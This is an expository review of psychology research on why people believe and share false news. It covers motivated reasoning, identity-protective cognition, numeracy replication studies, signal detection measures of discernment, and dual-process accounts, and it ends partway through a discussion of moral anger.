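# Accuracy as a Competing Motivation: Why People Judge and Share Information for Reasons Other Than Truth

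## What it means for accuracy to compete with other goals

Accuracy motivation is the wish to believe what is true and to share only what is true. Most people say they have it, but they also want to be liked by their friends, to be amused, and to see their side win. These wishes affect what they believe and post, whether or not the content is true. Fabricated political stories spread widely on social media in 2016, around the American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Since then, psychologists and political scientists have run many studies of how the wish for accuracy competes with these other motives.

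Most of these studies concern misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, defines the term broadly as anything demonstrably false or misleading, regardless of its source or the sender's intent. Experiments tend to use a narrower kind of misinformation, fabricated headlines that look like ordinary news and that a fact-checking site has already found false, mixed with true headlines from mainstream outlets.

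In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how important it was to them to share only accurate news on social media. The most common answer was "extremely important". Yet a headline's accuracy had made little difference to whether people in the same study said they would share it.

### One false headline

Anna, a hypothetical Democrat, is scrolling through her phone when she sees a headline claiming that the White House chef has quit because Donald Trump has eaten nothing but fast food for six months. She shares it. The headline is real, but the story is false. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) used it as a test item. Accuracy could have lost out here in at least three ways.

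She may never have asked herself whether the story was true. It was funny, forty people had already liked it, and she shared it. If a friend had asked her whether it really happened, she would have said "probably not" and not shared it.

Or she did ask whether the story was true and now sincerely believes it, but she judged it by a lower standard than she would apply to one about a Democratic president. She accepted thin evidence because the story fits what she already thinks of Trump and she would enjoy it being true.

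Or she knows it's made up and shares it because her followers will laugh or because it makes Trump look ridiculous.

Anna's account looks the same whether she believes the false headline she shared, knows it is false, or has not thought about whether it is true. A reminder to think about truth might stop her from sharing it if she had not thought about it, but it should do nothing if she already knows the story is false. If she believes it, thinking harder about its truth could even make her more comfortable sharing it.

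Alternatively, Anna may have wanted the truth, thought about it fairly, and got it wrong because she knew too little. In that case, nothing competed with accuracy. Such a mistake is hard to tell apart from biased judgement. Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out in *The Psychology of Fake News* that two truth-seeking people who get their news from rival outlets will end up with different factual beliefs, and will then reasonably find different headlines plausible.

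### What accuracy competes with

*The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal, and its terms have become standard. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach a true conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, for example that their own party is honest. When a directional goal affects how someone seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

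Kunda was writing about how people form beliefs, but people can share information for reasons that don't involve reaching a conclusion. It therefore makes sense to extend the idea of an accuracy goal to cover sharing true things as well as believing them. Many other goals can then compete with accuracy. Rathje and colleagues name belonging to a group and having status in it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, add that a post may stir moral feeling or simply seem amusing, interesting or important. Some people want to sow chaos. Hostility to opponents is another motive, and perhaps one of the strongest. In the research that van der Linden and colleagues reviewed, dislike of the other party appeared to drive sharing more than warmth towards one's own.

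Accuracy competes with other goals in the sense that several considerations bear on one decision, and accuracy may get little or no weight. The other goals are not opposed to truth. A true story can be hilarious, and a true scandal hurts an opponent at least as much as an invented one. Social goals can even favour accuracy, since many people hold back from sharing dubious stories for fear of looking foolish. For this reason, Pennycook and Rand think it is more useful to ask what makes people share false news *relative to* true news than to ask why they share falsehoods. If Anna shares everything that makes her laugh, amusement explains why she shares so much, but it explains a preference for false stories only if the false ones are funnier.

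### Why belief and sharing need separate measures

In van der Linden and colleagues' model, exposure to a false claim can raise belief in it, and belief can lead to sharing, but people can also share without believing. A record of shares therefore cannot show whether people believed what they shared. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) lists the explanations that remain open when a study measures only sharing: participants may have believed the false news, failed to assess it, known it was false and not cared, or shared it *because* it was false.

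Much of the debate about why people share false news centres on three accounts, which Pennycook and colleagues tested against each other. On the confusion-based account, people share false news because they mistakenly believe it. On the preference-based account, they recognise it as false but care more about something else, such as their political party. On the inattention-based account, they would rather share only accurate news but often do not think about accuracy when deciding what to share.

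These accounts do not match the three Annas exactly. Pennycook and colleagues classify politically motivated reasoning as confusion, along with ignorance and poor digital literacy, because in each case the person ends up believing the falsehood. So even if "confusion" explains some share of the problem, partisan motives may have produced that confusion. Partisanship may also matter even when few people knowingly share falsehoods, since it may already have shaped what they believe.

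It is hard to measure both what people believe and what they would share, because asking about one can change their answers about the other. Asking whether a headline is accurate makes people think about accuracy, which they may fail to do on their phones. Conversely, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, found in an experiment with 3,157 Americans that considering whether to share news made people worse at telling true from false. Many researchers therefore ask one randomly chosen group about accuracy and another about sharing. They learn how often each group said yes, but not whether any particular person who would share a headline also believed it.

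*Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) reports that people's answers about sharing distinguished true from false better when they were asked to respond to the best of their knowledge than when they were asked what they would consider sharing. Their answers about accuracy did not change in this way. Some of the gap between belief and sharing may therefore come from how researchers usually phrase the two questions.

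### Counting headlines

Suppose Anna sees twenty headlines, ten true and ten false. She calls 7 of the true ones true, and 2 of the false ones. Her truth discernment is the difference between the two rates:

7/10 − 2/10 = 0.5

Now suppose she says she would share 5 of the true headlines and 4 of the false ones. Her sharing discernment is the same subtraction applied to sharing:

5/10 − 4/10 = 0.1

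So Anna is fairly good at spotting false headlines but hardly uses that skill when she shares. She would share four false headlines and believes only two, so she would share at least two that she doesn't believe. These numbers don't show whether she forgot to consider if those headlines were true or shared them knowing they probably weren't.

Some studies use average ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and Rathje and colleagues subtract raw counts of headlines, but the logic is the same, and the scores can mislead in the same ways. Suppose a reminder about accuracy brings Anna down from four false shares to three. Her sharing discernment rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which a researcher could truthfully call a doubling, although she changed her decision on only one headline in twenty. She could also reach 0.2 by sharing one more true headline and as much false news as before. If she stopped sharing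 altogether, her score would be zero, the same as if she shared all twenty. A discernment score is much easier to interpret alongside the rates of true and false sharing used to calculate it.

### Separating skill from a lean towards "true"

Truth discernment has a similar weakness, because someone who believes every headline and someone who believes none both score zero. Counting correct answers doesn't distinguish them either, since both get half right when there are equal numbers of true and false items. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) raises this problem about many existing surveys.

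Signal detection theory, a method psychologists first developed to study perception, deals with this by estimating two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell true items from false ones. The threshold is how believable an item must seem before the person will call it true. Lowering a smoke alarm's threshold, so that it goes off at a fainter trace of smoke, catches more fires but also sets it off more often for burnt toast, without making it any better at distinguishing the two.

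The calculation starts from the hit rate H, the proportion of true headlines a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA, the proportion of false headlines they call true. (A true headline called false is a miss, and a false one called false is a correct rejection.) Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the standard formulas:

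d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the threshold. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly +1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a tendency to answer "false", and a negative c means a tendency to answer "true". The usual version assumes that true and false items vary equally in how believable they seem. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust those proportions slightly towards 50% before calculating.

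The table compares an invented even-handed reader with an invented partisan. Concordant headlines favour the reader's own side; discordant ones favour the other.

| Reader and headlines | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, all headlines | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Partisan, concordant | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Partisan, discordant | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 |

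The partisan is as good as the even-handed reader at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side they favor. But she believes half of the false stories that suit her and rejects half of the true stories that don't. Her bias lies entirely in her threshold for calling a headline true. If a researcher pooled her answers across both sides' headlines, she would call 67% of true headlines true and 33% of false ones, for a c of zero and a d′ of about 0.88. She would wrongly appear unbiased and slightly less skilled than the even-handed reader.

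Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, call the gap between the two thresholds myside bias. The invented partisan's myside bias is about 1.0. Among 274 American Democrats and Republicans who judged 80 political headlines, myside bias averaged 0.66, with a mean d′ of 0.52 and a mean c of 0.38. These participants leaned towards disbelief overall and called fewer than half of the true headlines true. Sensitivity, threshold and myside bias each helped predict who would accept false headlines, after allowing for the other two.

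Real data also show that people's tendency to say "true" can shift while their ability to tell true from false barely changes. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023), participants judged statements by politicians. A statement's fit with participants' politics had an effect of about 0.66 on their tendency to say "true", but only about 0.08 on their ability to tell true from false. They were slightly more able to do so with statements from their own side.

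Pennycook and Rand took the slight advantage for concordant news as evidence that political motives are not the main reason people fail to tell true from false. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two of Pennycook and Rand's earlier studies and found a clear partisan difference in thresholds. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns how well people tell true from false and the second concerns how readily they accept a story. But even a large gap in thresholds does not establish a motive. Anna may accept anti-Trump stories more readily because she wants them to be true, or because the news she reads has given her reasons to expect them, and c would be the same in either case.

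### What different studies can show

Researchers in this field rely mainly on survey experiments, which let them ask about belief as well as sharing. Because they assign people to conditions at random, they can identify what caused a difference between groups. However, these experiments record only an intention to share, which has no consequences for the participant and reaches no audience. Some answers may also be expressive responding, where partisans give the answer that shows loyalty to their side instead of the one they believe.

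Many of these experiments test an accuracy prompt, a message or task that makes people think about accuracy without telling them which claims are false. If people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy, a prompt should improve what they share. It should make little difference to people who knowingly share falsehoods. Other experiments pay participants for correct answers, or for guessing what their political allies will like. Rathje and colleagues argue that changing the motive in this way separates motivated judgement from differences in prior knowledge, because the payment gives participants no new facts. However, paid participants may report what they think fact-checkers believe rather than their own opinion.

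Records from social media platforms show what people actually posted to an audience they cared about. They rarely show which posts a user read but didn't share, and they don't measure belief. Researchers can use these records to establish that some kinds of people share more false news than others, but can't easily use them to explain why.

Field experiments on platforms combine random assignment with real posts, which makes them the closest test of whether survey results hold outside surveys. But they provide a good deal less detail. Pennycook and colleagues sent accuracy messages to Twitter users but could not see whether or when the users read them. They also scored the quality of what users shared by the website each link led to, without checking whether the particular article was true.

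## Theory: how identity can bend the judgement of what is true

Suppose Anna did stop to ask whether the White House chef had really quit, and decided that the story was true. She would believe she had considered the evidence. *The case for motivated reasoning* explains how people can reason sincerely and still tend to reach the conclusion they wanted.

Psychologists argued for years about whether wishes affect reasoning at all. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. They thought this could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Researchers have since raised the same objection in work on political news, and it remains a difficult problem for theories about identity.

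### Building a case for the conclusion one wants

Kunda proposed that wanting a conclusion affects belief indirectly, perhaps by changing the question a person asks. Someone who hopes her date is nice asks herself "Is he nice?" People testing an idea tend to look for things that fit it, so she recalls his kind remarks before his rude ones. She then tries to build a case that she thinks would persuade a neutral observer, adding general beliefs ("shy people often seem cold at first") and whatever rules of inference help. If she succeeds, she accepts the conclusion, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different material to mind.

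Kunda reviewed experiments on each kind of material. To study memories, researchers persuaded some students that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster.

Beliefs about the world shifted too. Klein and Kunda showed people a man getting a perfect score on a history quiz, and told them he would be either their partner or their opponent in a later game. People who expected to play against him thought less of his ability than people who expected to play with him. They also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student would score higher, both of which make a perfect score less impressive.

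The evidence on rules of inference is less clear. Ginossar and Trope used a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. When most people estimate the chance that the cab was green, they ignore how common green cabs are, although it matters to the answer. People who had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use that information, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. But Kunda acknowledged that the design couldn't rule out the possibility that playing a lawyer just made them think harder.

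The need for a justification limits how far people's motives can bend their judgement. The quiz-winner's future opponents still rated him above average. After hearing that introversion was better, extraverts described themselves as a little less extraverted, but still as extraverts. In another study, men knew little about a woman beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. Those who expected to date her didn't rate her as more likeable than the other men did. Kunda's explanation is that they knew too little to justify a higher rating. Anna can easily justify believing the chef story, since she has seen photographs of Trump with hamburgers. She would find it harder to believe that he had secretly become a vegan, however much she might like the idea.

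### Wanting to be accurate doesn't always help

Accuracy goals also change how people think. In several of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. But Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify their judgements had this effect only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, had no effect.

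Asking people to be fair isn't always enough either. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and one concluding that they don't. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with. In a later experiment, telling people to be objective made no difference, but the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. A reminder to be objective does little for people who think they already are, but a specific instruction can show them what they have missed.

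Kunda suspected that caring more about accuracy could make a directional bias worse, because people might put the extra effort into finding better justifications for the conclusion they prefer. She noted that nobody had yet seriously tried to test this.

### Defending a belief and pleasing an audience

Her directional goals include quite different motives. The psychologists Serena Chen and Shelly Chaiken distinguish three motives in their work on the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of how people respond to persuasion. People with an accuracy motive want their judgements to fit the facts. Those with a defence motive want to protect beliefs tied to their interests or their sense of who they are. Those with an impression motive want to hold or voice opinions that will please the people around them.

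The difference between defence and impression motives matters a lot for sharing. If Anna is defending her view of Trump, she will believe the chef story even when she is alone. If she wants to make an impression, she may post it for her friends and never mention it to her Republican in-laws. People can act on any of these motives using quick rules of thumb or careful thought. Someone who wants approval might repeat what everyone else is saying, or spend an hour writing a post that offends nobody.

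### When a false belief is cheap and dissent is expensive

The legal scholar Dan Kahan built the best-known theory of the defence motive in politics. His concept of identity-protective cognition refers to motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a valued group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that such reasoning can serve a person's interests very well.

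A hypothetical man who runs a garage in an oil town wrongly believes that humans aren't warming the planet. His vote, driving and conversation are too small to affect the climate or climate policy. If his opinion has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a policy worth $10,000 to him, being wrong costs him a hundredth of a cent on average. If he changes his mind and says so, he may lose friends and customers, and losing even one customer would cost him more. A professor in a liberal college town who came to doubt gun control would face similar incentives.

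Each person gains by reading the evidence as their neighbours do. Everyone loses if the whole country does this, because voters then can't agree on basic facts, but no individual can fix that by reading the evidence differently. Kahan and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing.

In this theory, identity can bend people's judgement of a factual question when a position on it has come to signal membership in a group. This isn't true of every question. Americans haven't split into camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and on most such questions people of all abilities accept the best evidence.

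I find one step in this argument weaker than the rest.

 

The incentives explain why the garage owner would *say* what his neighbours say, but he could do that without believing it. Kahan's defenders can plausibly reply that years of pretending are tiring and that sincere people are more convincing, but the theory still needs evidence that identity changes judgement itself.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

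Kahan and colleagues looked for that evidence in a test of arithmetic. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a set of word problems that measured numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each participant then saw the results of one made-up study. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
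| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Did the cream help? Most people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that it did. But the groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between rates of improvement:

With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

People who used the cream were less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

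Other participants saw the same numbers in a study of cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

| | Crime decreased | Crime increased |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

Here the correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, which suits conservatives. For both topics, the researchers also made a version with the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct answer, so that the gun table suits liberals.

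Kahan and colleagues predicted that the most numerate people would disagree most about guns, because they would accept the quick answer when they liked it and work through the percentages when they didn't. If people instead disagree because they can't follow the evidence, the most numerate should disagree least.

Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. High numeracy helped on the skin cream question regardless of politics, but on the gun question it helped mostly when the correct answer suited the participant's side. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that partisans with low numeracy (three problems right) would be 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side. For those with high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points.

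That result became famous, but the estimate is not very precise. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as low as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, and they were split across four tables and two political sides, which leaves roughly fourteen people in each combination.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

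Other teams have mostly failed to find the same pattern. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had argued that earlier failures might reflect small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel drawn at random from the population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They used the original study's numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

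Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger for the less numerate half (19 points) than for the more numerate half (2 points), although this difference could be chance.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) also found no sign that numeracy increased political bias among 1,000 Americans recruited online. They report that Persson and colleagues found no general effect either, in a preregistered replication with 3,000 people. Yu and Opfer's own test was weak because their participants' politics only loosely predicted their views on gun control. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues provides stronger evidence.

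The claim that better reasoners are generally more biased therefore looks doubtful. The simpler claim, that people do better when the right answer suits their side, has better support, but not from every study. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 participants with similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all the tables, whichever answer was correct.

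### Weighing accuracy against other goals

Identity could still affect belief even if the effect is not strongest among clever people. In *The Partisan Brain* (2018), Van Bavel and Pereira propose a broader model in which people value a belief not only for being accurate but also for helping them belong to a group, gain status, feel morally right or make sense of a confusing world. Party loyalty can serve all of these other goals. When their combined value exceeds the value of being accurate, belief shifts towards the party's position. People then adjust according to how the belief works out for them.

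The model suggests that bias can be reduced by making accuracy more valuable or by meeting people's other needs in a different way. For example, someone with close friends outside politics might have less need to agree with their party. But the model includes so many goals that it can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers have to measure or change a particular goal in advance.

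Some of the evidence that Van Bavel and Pereira cite has other explanations. In one set of experiments, people judged a welfare policy by their own ideology until they learned which party supported it, and then mostly followed their party. This could be loyalty, or a sensible shortcut for busy voters who trust their party to have read the details. Trump's supporters were more likely than other people to pick a photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration crowd as Trump's 2017 crowd. Some of them may have known which was which and enjoyed giving the loyal answer.

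The original identity-based model was mainly about belief. In *Political Psychology in the Digital (mis)Information age*, Van Bavel, Harris and colleagues (2021) proposed a model of both believing and sharing news. A 2024 revision of the original model also covers both. The revision also considers the information around a person: whether partisans look for more evidence, where they look, and which sources they trust.

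People can also form false beliefs without wanting them to be true, by trusting an unreliable outlet while trying their best to be accurate.

### Same evidence, different starting points

This is the 1970s objection again, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is. The rule describes how someone who cares only about truth should change her mind when she sees new evidence. Suppose Anna and her Republican neighbour Ben read the same report, which says that handgun bans cut crime. Before reading it, Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that such bans cut crime, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%.

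Neither knows the outlet, so both give it a 50% chance of being careful. They agree that a careful outlet would publish this report with probability 0.9 if bans cut crime and 0.1 if they don't. A careless one would publish it with probability 0.5 either way. Averaging over the two kinds of outlet, the report has a probability of 0.7 if bans cut crime and 0.3 if they don't. Bayes' rule then gives each reader's new belief that bans cut crime:

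Anna: (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90%

Ben: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

They can also update their opinion of the outlet. The chance that it is careful becomes:

Anna: 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.62 ≈ 60%

Ben: 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.38 ≈ 34%

Anna now trusts the outlet more than she did, and Ben trusts it less, though neither wanted a particular answer. An observer would still see a Democrat praising a report and a Republican finding fault with it, just as the two sides did with the studies of capital punishment.

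Ben moved towards Anna's view, from 20% to 37%. If he had moved away from it, that would look more like motivated reasoning, but it wouldn't be proof, because he might think that this outlet prints such reports mostly when the facts point the other way. The political scientist Andrew Little argues more generally that someone with a directional goal can end up with the same beliefs as an unbiased person who started from different assumptions.

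Prior beliefs can also affect results in the table experiments by changing how carefully people check the numbers, even though the correct answer depends only on the table. If a bathroom scale showed that you had lost twenty kilos overnight, you would weigh yourself again. Someone who is confident that gun bans work has a similar reason to recheck a table that seems to show they don't. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have argued that good reasoners may rely more on their prior beliefs, which could produce Kahan's pattern without any wish to protect an identity.

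Some evidence supports this. Kunda described an experiment in which people examined the surprising claim that caffeine is good for health as critically as they examined claims that threatened them. Yu and Opfer found that numeracy helped more when the correct answer matched what participants already thought. This held for guns and also for skin cream, a topic on which few people's friendships depend. But Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and their data also show, puzzlingly, that more numerate people did worse when the correct answer was that crime or rashes had decreased.

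Prior beliefs may not explain everything, however. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about the topic, the advantage of a politically congenial answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that identity has some effect of its own, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Surveys measure prior beliefs roughly, and any influence of those beliefs that the survey misses can look like an effect of identity.

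In *Identity concerns drive belief*, Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) tested identity against two rival explanations: that people prefer news that fits their stereotypes, and that they prefer news that supports their values. They favour identity. But when the same people both want to think badly of the other party and expect it to behave badly, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### How to separate a wish from an expectation

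The best way to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs is to assign motives at random. Klein and Kunda's quiz did this, since being someone's opponent is no evidence of how much history he knows. The two groups had the same prior beliefs on average, so the difference in their judgements must have come from what they wanted.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a political identity, but they can assign them to new groups. *Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three experiments with 1,459 participants in arbitrary groups. Participants were more likely to believe statements that members of their own group endorsed. In one experiment, the researchers made some participants feel socially excluded, and those participants became less willing to believe the other group. Exclusion gave them no information about whether the statements were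 true, so this is good evidence that social needs can affect belief. The effect seems to work through trust, however. The experiments show that people may believe their own side more readily, but not that they will reject strong evidence to protect a long-held political identity.

To test that, researchers could first measure what participants believe about a political claim and how much they trust its source. They could then tell a randomly chosen half that members of their own party will see their answers, and show everyone the same evidence. Prior beliefs couldn't explain a difference between the halves. Paying participants for a correct answer to a private follow-up question would help show whether they had changed their minds or only their public answers. The study would also need a third group who expect an audience of unknown politics, because expecting any audience can make people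 think more carefully.

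## Theory: how quick thinking and limited attention can leave accuracy out

Anna may have had no strong wish to believe the chef story. Theories of quick thinking try to explain how she could have believed it on a first impression she never checked, and theories of limited attention how she could have shared it without thinking about whether it was true.

### Fast answers and slow ones

Dual-process theory holds that judgement combines fast, intuitive thinking with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. Intuitive answers come to mind automatically. Deliberate thinking can overrule them, but it takes effort, so people often skip it.

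The usual demonstration of quick thinking is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, and in one study 65% gave that answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

This puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. A high score suggests that someone tends to check their first impressions, although scoring well also takes some skill with numbers.

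Psychologists have drawn two opposite predictions about political news from dual-process theory. On the classical account, deliberation corrects mistakes, so reflective people should be better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favour. On the motivated account, which draws on Kahan's work on numeracy and gun control, people use deliberation to defend their side. Reflective partisans should then be more likely to believe false stories that suit them, because they are better at finding reasons to. If Anna is a reflective Democrat, she should doubt the chef story more than other Democrats do under the classical account, and less under the motivated account.

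### Lazy, not biased

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested these predictions in two studies with 3,446 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines that looked like Facebook posts, then took a seven-question version of the reflection test. Some headlines favoured Democrats and others Republicans. One study added non-political stories, such as a false report that Iceland was paying immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women.

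Under the motivated account, reflection scores should correlate positively with belief in false headlines that suit the reader's side. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, the correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.20 in the other. Among those who preferred Trump, it was −0.08, which could be chance, and −0.14. More reflective people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones overall, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.22. Correlations of that size are typical in research on differences between people, but reflection scores accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in this ability.

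Pennycook and Rand then examined how reflective people judged individual headlines. A separate group had rated how likely each headline was to be true. Reflective people rated the headlines this group found implausible as less accurate than other people did, and tended to rate the plausible ones as more accurate. A headline's plausibility strongly predicted how belief in it varied with reflection (correlations of about 0.8 for both political camps), while the party it favoured did not.

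Reflection seems to help because people compare a story with what they already know. This works well on fabricated news, which is often absurd, but a careful reader could still believe a plausible false story or reject a strange true one. Pennycook and Rand similarly argue that most people don't know enough climate science to reason their way to the right answer, so thinking harder may not move them towards it. That might be why reflection is associated with polarisation on some scientific questions but not on fake headlines.

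They also mention Kahan's suggestion that being asked to assess accuracy may itself make people more analytical and objective than usual. If so, the study shows how well reflective people can judge news, but not necessarily how well they judge it while scrolling.

The results for sharing were much weaker. Reflective people were less willing to share false headlines, but also less willing to share true ones. For political headlines, the correlations between reflection and sharing discernment ranged from −0.02 to 0.12. Pennycook and Rand's later review cites survey experiments in which reflective people were more discerning about what they shared. A link may therefore exist, but *Lazy, not biased* is mainly evidence about belief.

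### Seven seconds and five dots

Reflective people differ from others in many ways, including education, so a correlation can't show that reflection itself is the cause. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, therefore varied how much people could deliberate.

About 600 participants judged each headline twice. Before each first judgement, they memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then had seven seconds to answer while remembering the pattern, which used up some of the mental capacity that deliberation needs. Afterwards, they saw the headline again, with no dots and no time limit, and could change their answer. Another 400 or so participants judged each headline once, with no time limit.

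When people had time to think, they believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. This happened whether or not the headlines suited their politics. People believed headlines that suited their politics more than those that didn't, but this gap was as large in their quick answers as in their considered ones. Under the motivated account, time to think should have widened the gap.

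Compared with the separate unhurried group, people answering under time pressure were again more willing to believe false headlines of both kinds, but also less willing to believe true stories that favoured the other side. Deliberation may therefore help people accept unwelcome truths as well as reject falsehoods, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

The seven-second time limit is hard to interpret because it was the average time that people in a pre-test took to read a headline. Slower readers may not have finished, so some of their mistakes could come from poor reading rather than a lack of deliberation.

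In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. A language model rewrote some of the day's real headlines, either paraphrasing them or inserting false information. On about half of the occasions, chosen at random, participants had only seven seconds to read the item, but they could always take as long as they wanted to judge it.

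The reading limit raised the perceived accuracy of false news by 0.22 on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on that of true news, which narrowed the gap between them by about a quarter. So people who have only skimmed a text can be worse at spotting falsehoods, even with unlimited time to think. The study also suggests that the effect extends beyond a single sitting at a computer.

However, the time limit had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the news. They said they would share only about 7% of false items and 11% of true ones, which left little room for a difference to appear. They had also just rated the accuracy of every item, so the study is a poor guide to what hurried people do when nobody has asked them about accuracy.

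### Careful readers can still be partisan

The title *Lazy, not biased* presents laziness and bias as alternative explanations, but Gawronski argues in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* that they aren't alternatives. People are slightly better at telling true news from false when it suits their politics. Gawronski says this isn't evidence against partisan bias, because that bias lies in how readily people accept stories from each side, not in how well they tell true from false.

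Measured this way, the partisan gap is large. Gawronski points to pooled data on 15,442 people from 14 studies in Pennycook and Rand's own review. On a standardised scale, political concordance had an effect of about 0.70 on overall belief, compared with about 0.45 for the effect of reflection on discernment.

But those figures measure effects on two different things, so they don't show which is the main reason people believe false news. Pennycook and Rand can also point out that people typically believe true stories that favour the other side much more than false stories that favour their own. Partisanship shifts people's judgements without making them indifferent to truth. Gawronski accepts that this shift doesn't have to come from motivated reasoning.

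In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments in which they showed 2,423 participants statements without a source. In many earlier studies, false headlines came with dubious web addresses and true ones with the names of famous newspapers, so a careful reader could have done well just by looking at the source.

Participants who reflected more as they took in the statements were better at telling true from false. Partisan bias was unrelated to this ability and increased with people's confidence in their judgements. It was also a better and more reliable predictor of who would fall for misinformation than the ability to tell true from false.

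These findings fit with those of Bago and colleagues, who found that the partisan gap was already there in people's seven-second answers and that deliberation neither widened nor closed it. If Anna slowed down, she might realise that a president could hardly eat nothing but fast food for six months, but she would probably still be more inclined to believe bad news about Trump than about a Democrat.

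### What anger does to a decision

People also decide in haste because they are upset. *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online* (Petrova, 2026) describes three experiments in which psychologists at Shenzhen University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied anger and disgust at other people's wrongdoing.

In one study, 116 university students read false headlines about minor or severe wrongs, each labeled as coming from a source with high or low credibility. Before saying whether they would share a headline, some students rated how angry it made them, some rated their disgust, and a control group rated how well they were paying attention. Those who rated their anger were more willing than the others to share stories from low-credibility sources. Rating disgust had no such effect. The researchers argue that anger makes people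 want to confront a wrongdoer, while disgust makes them want to keep away.

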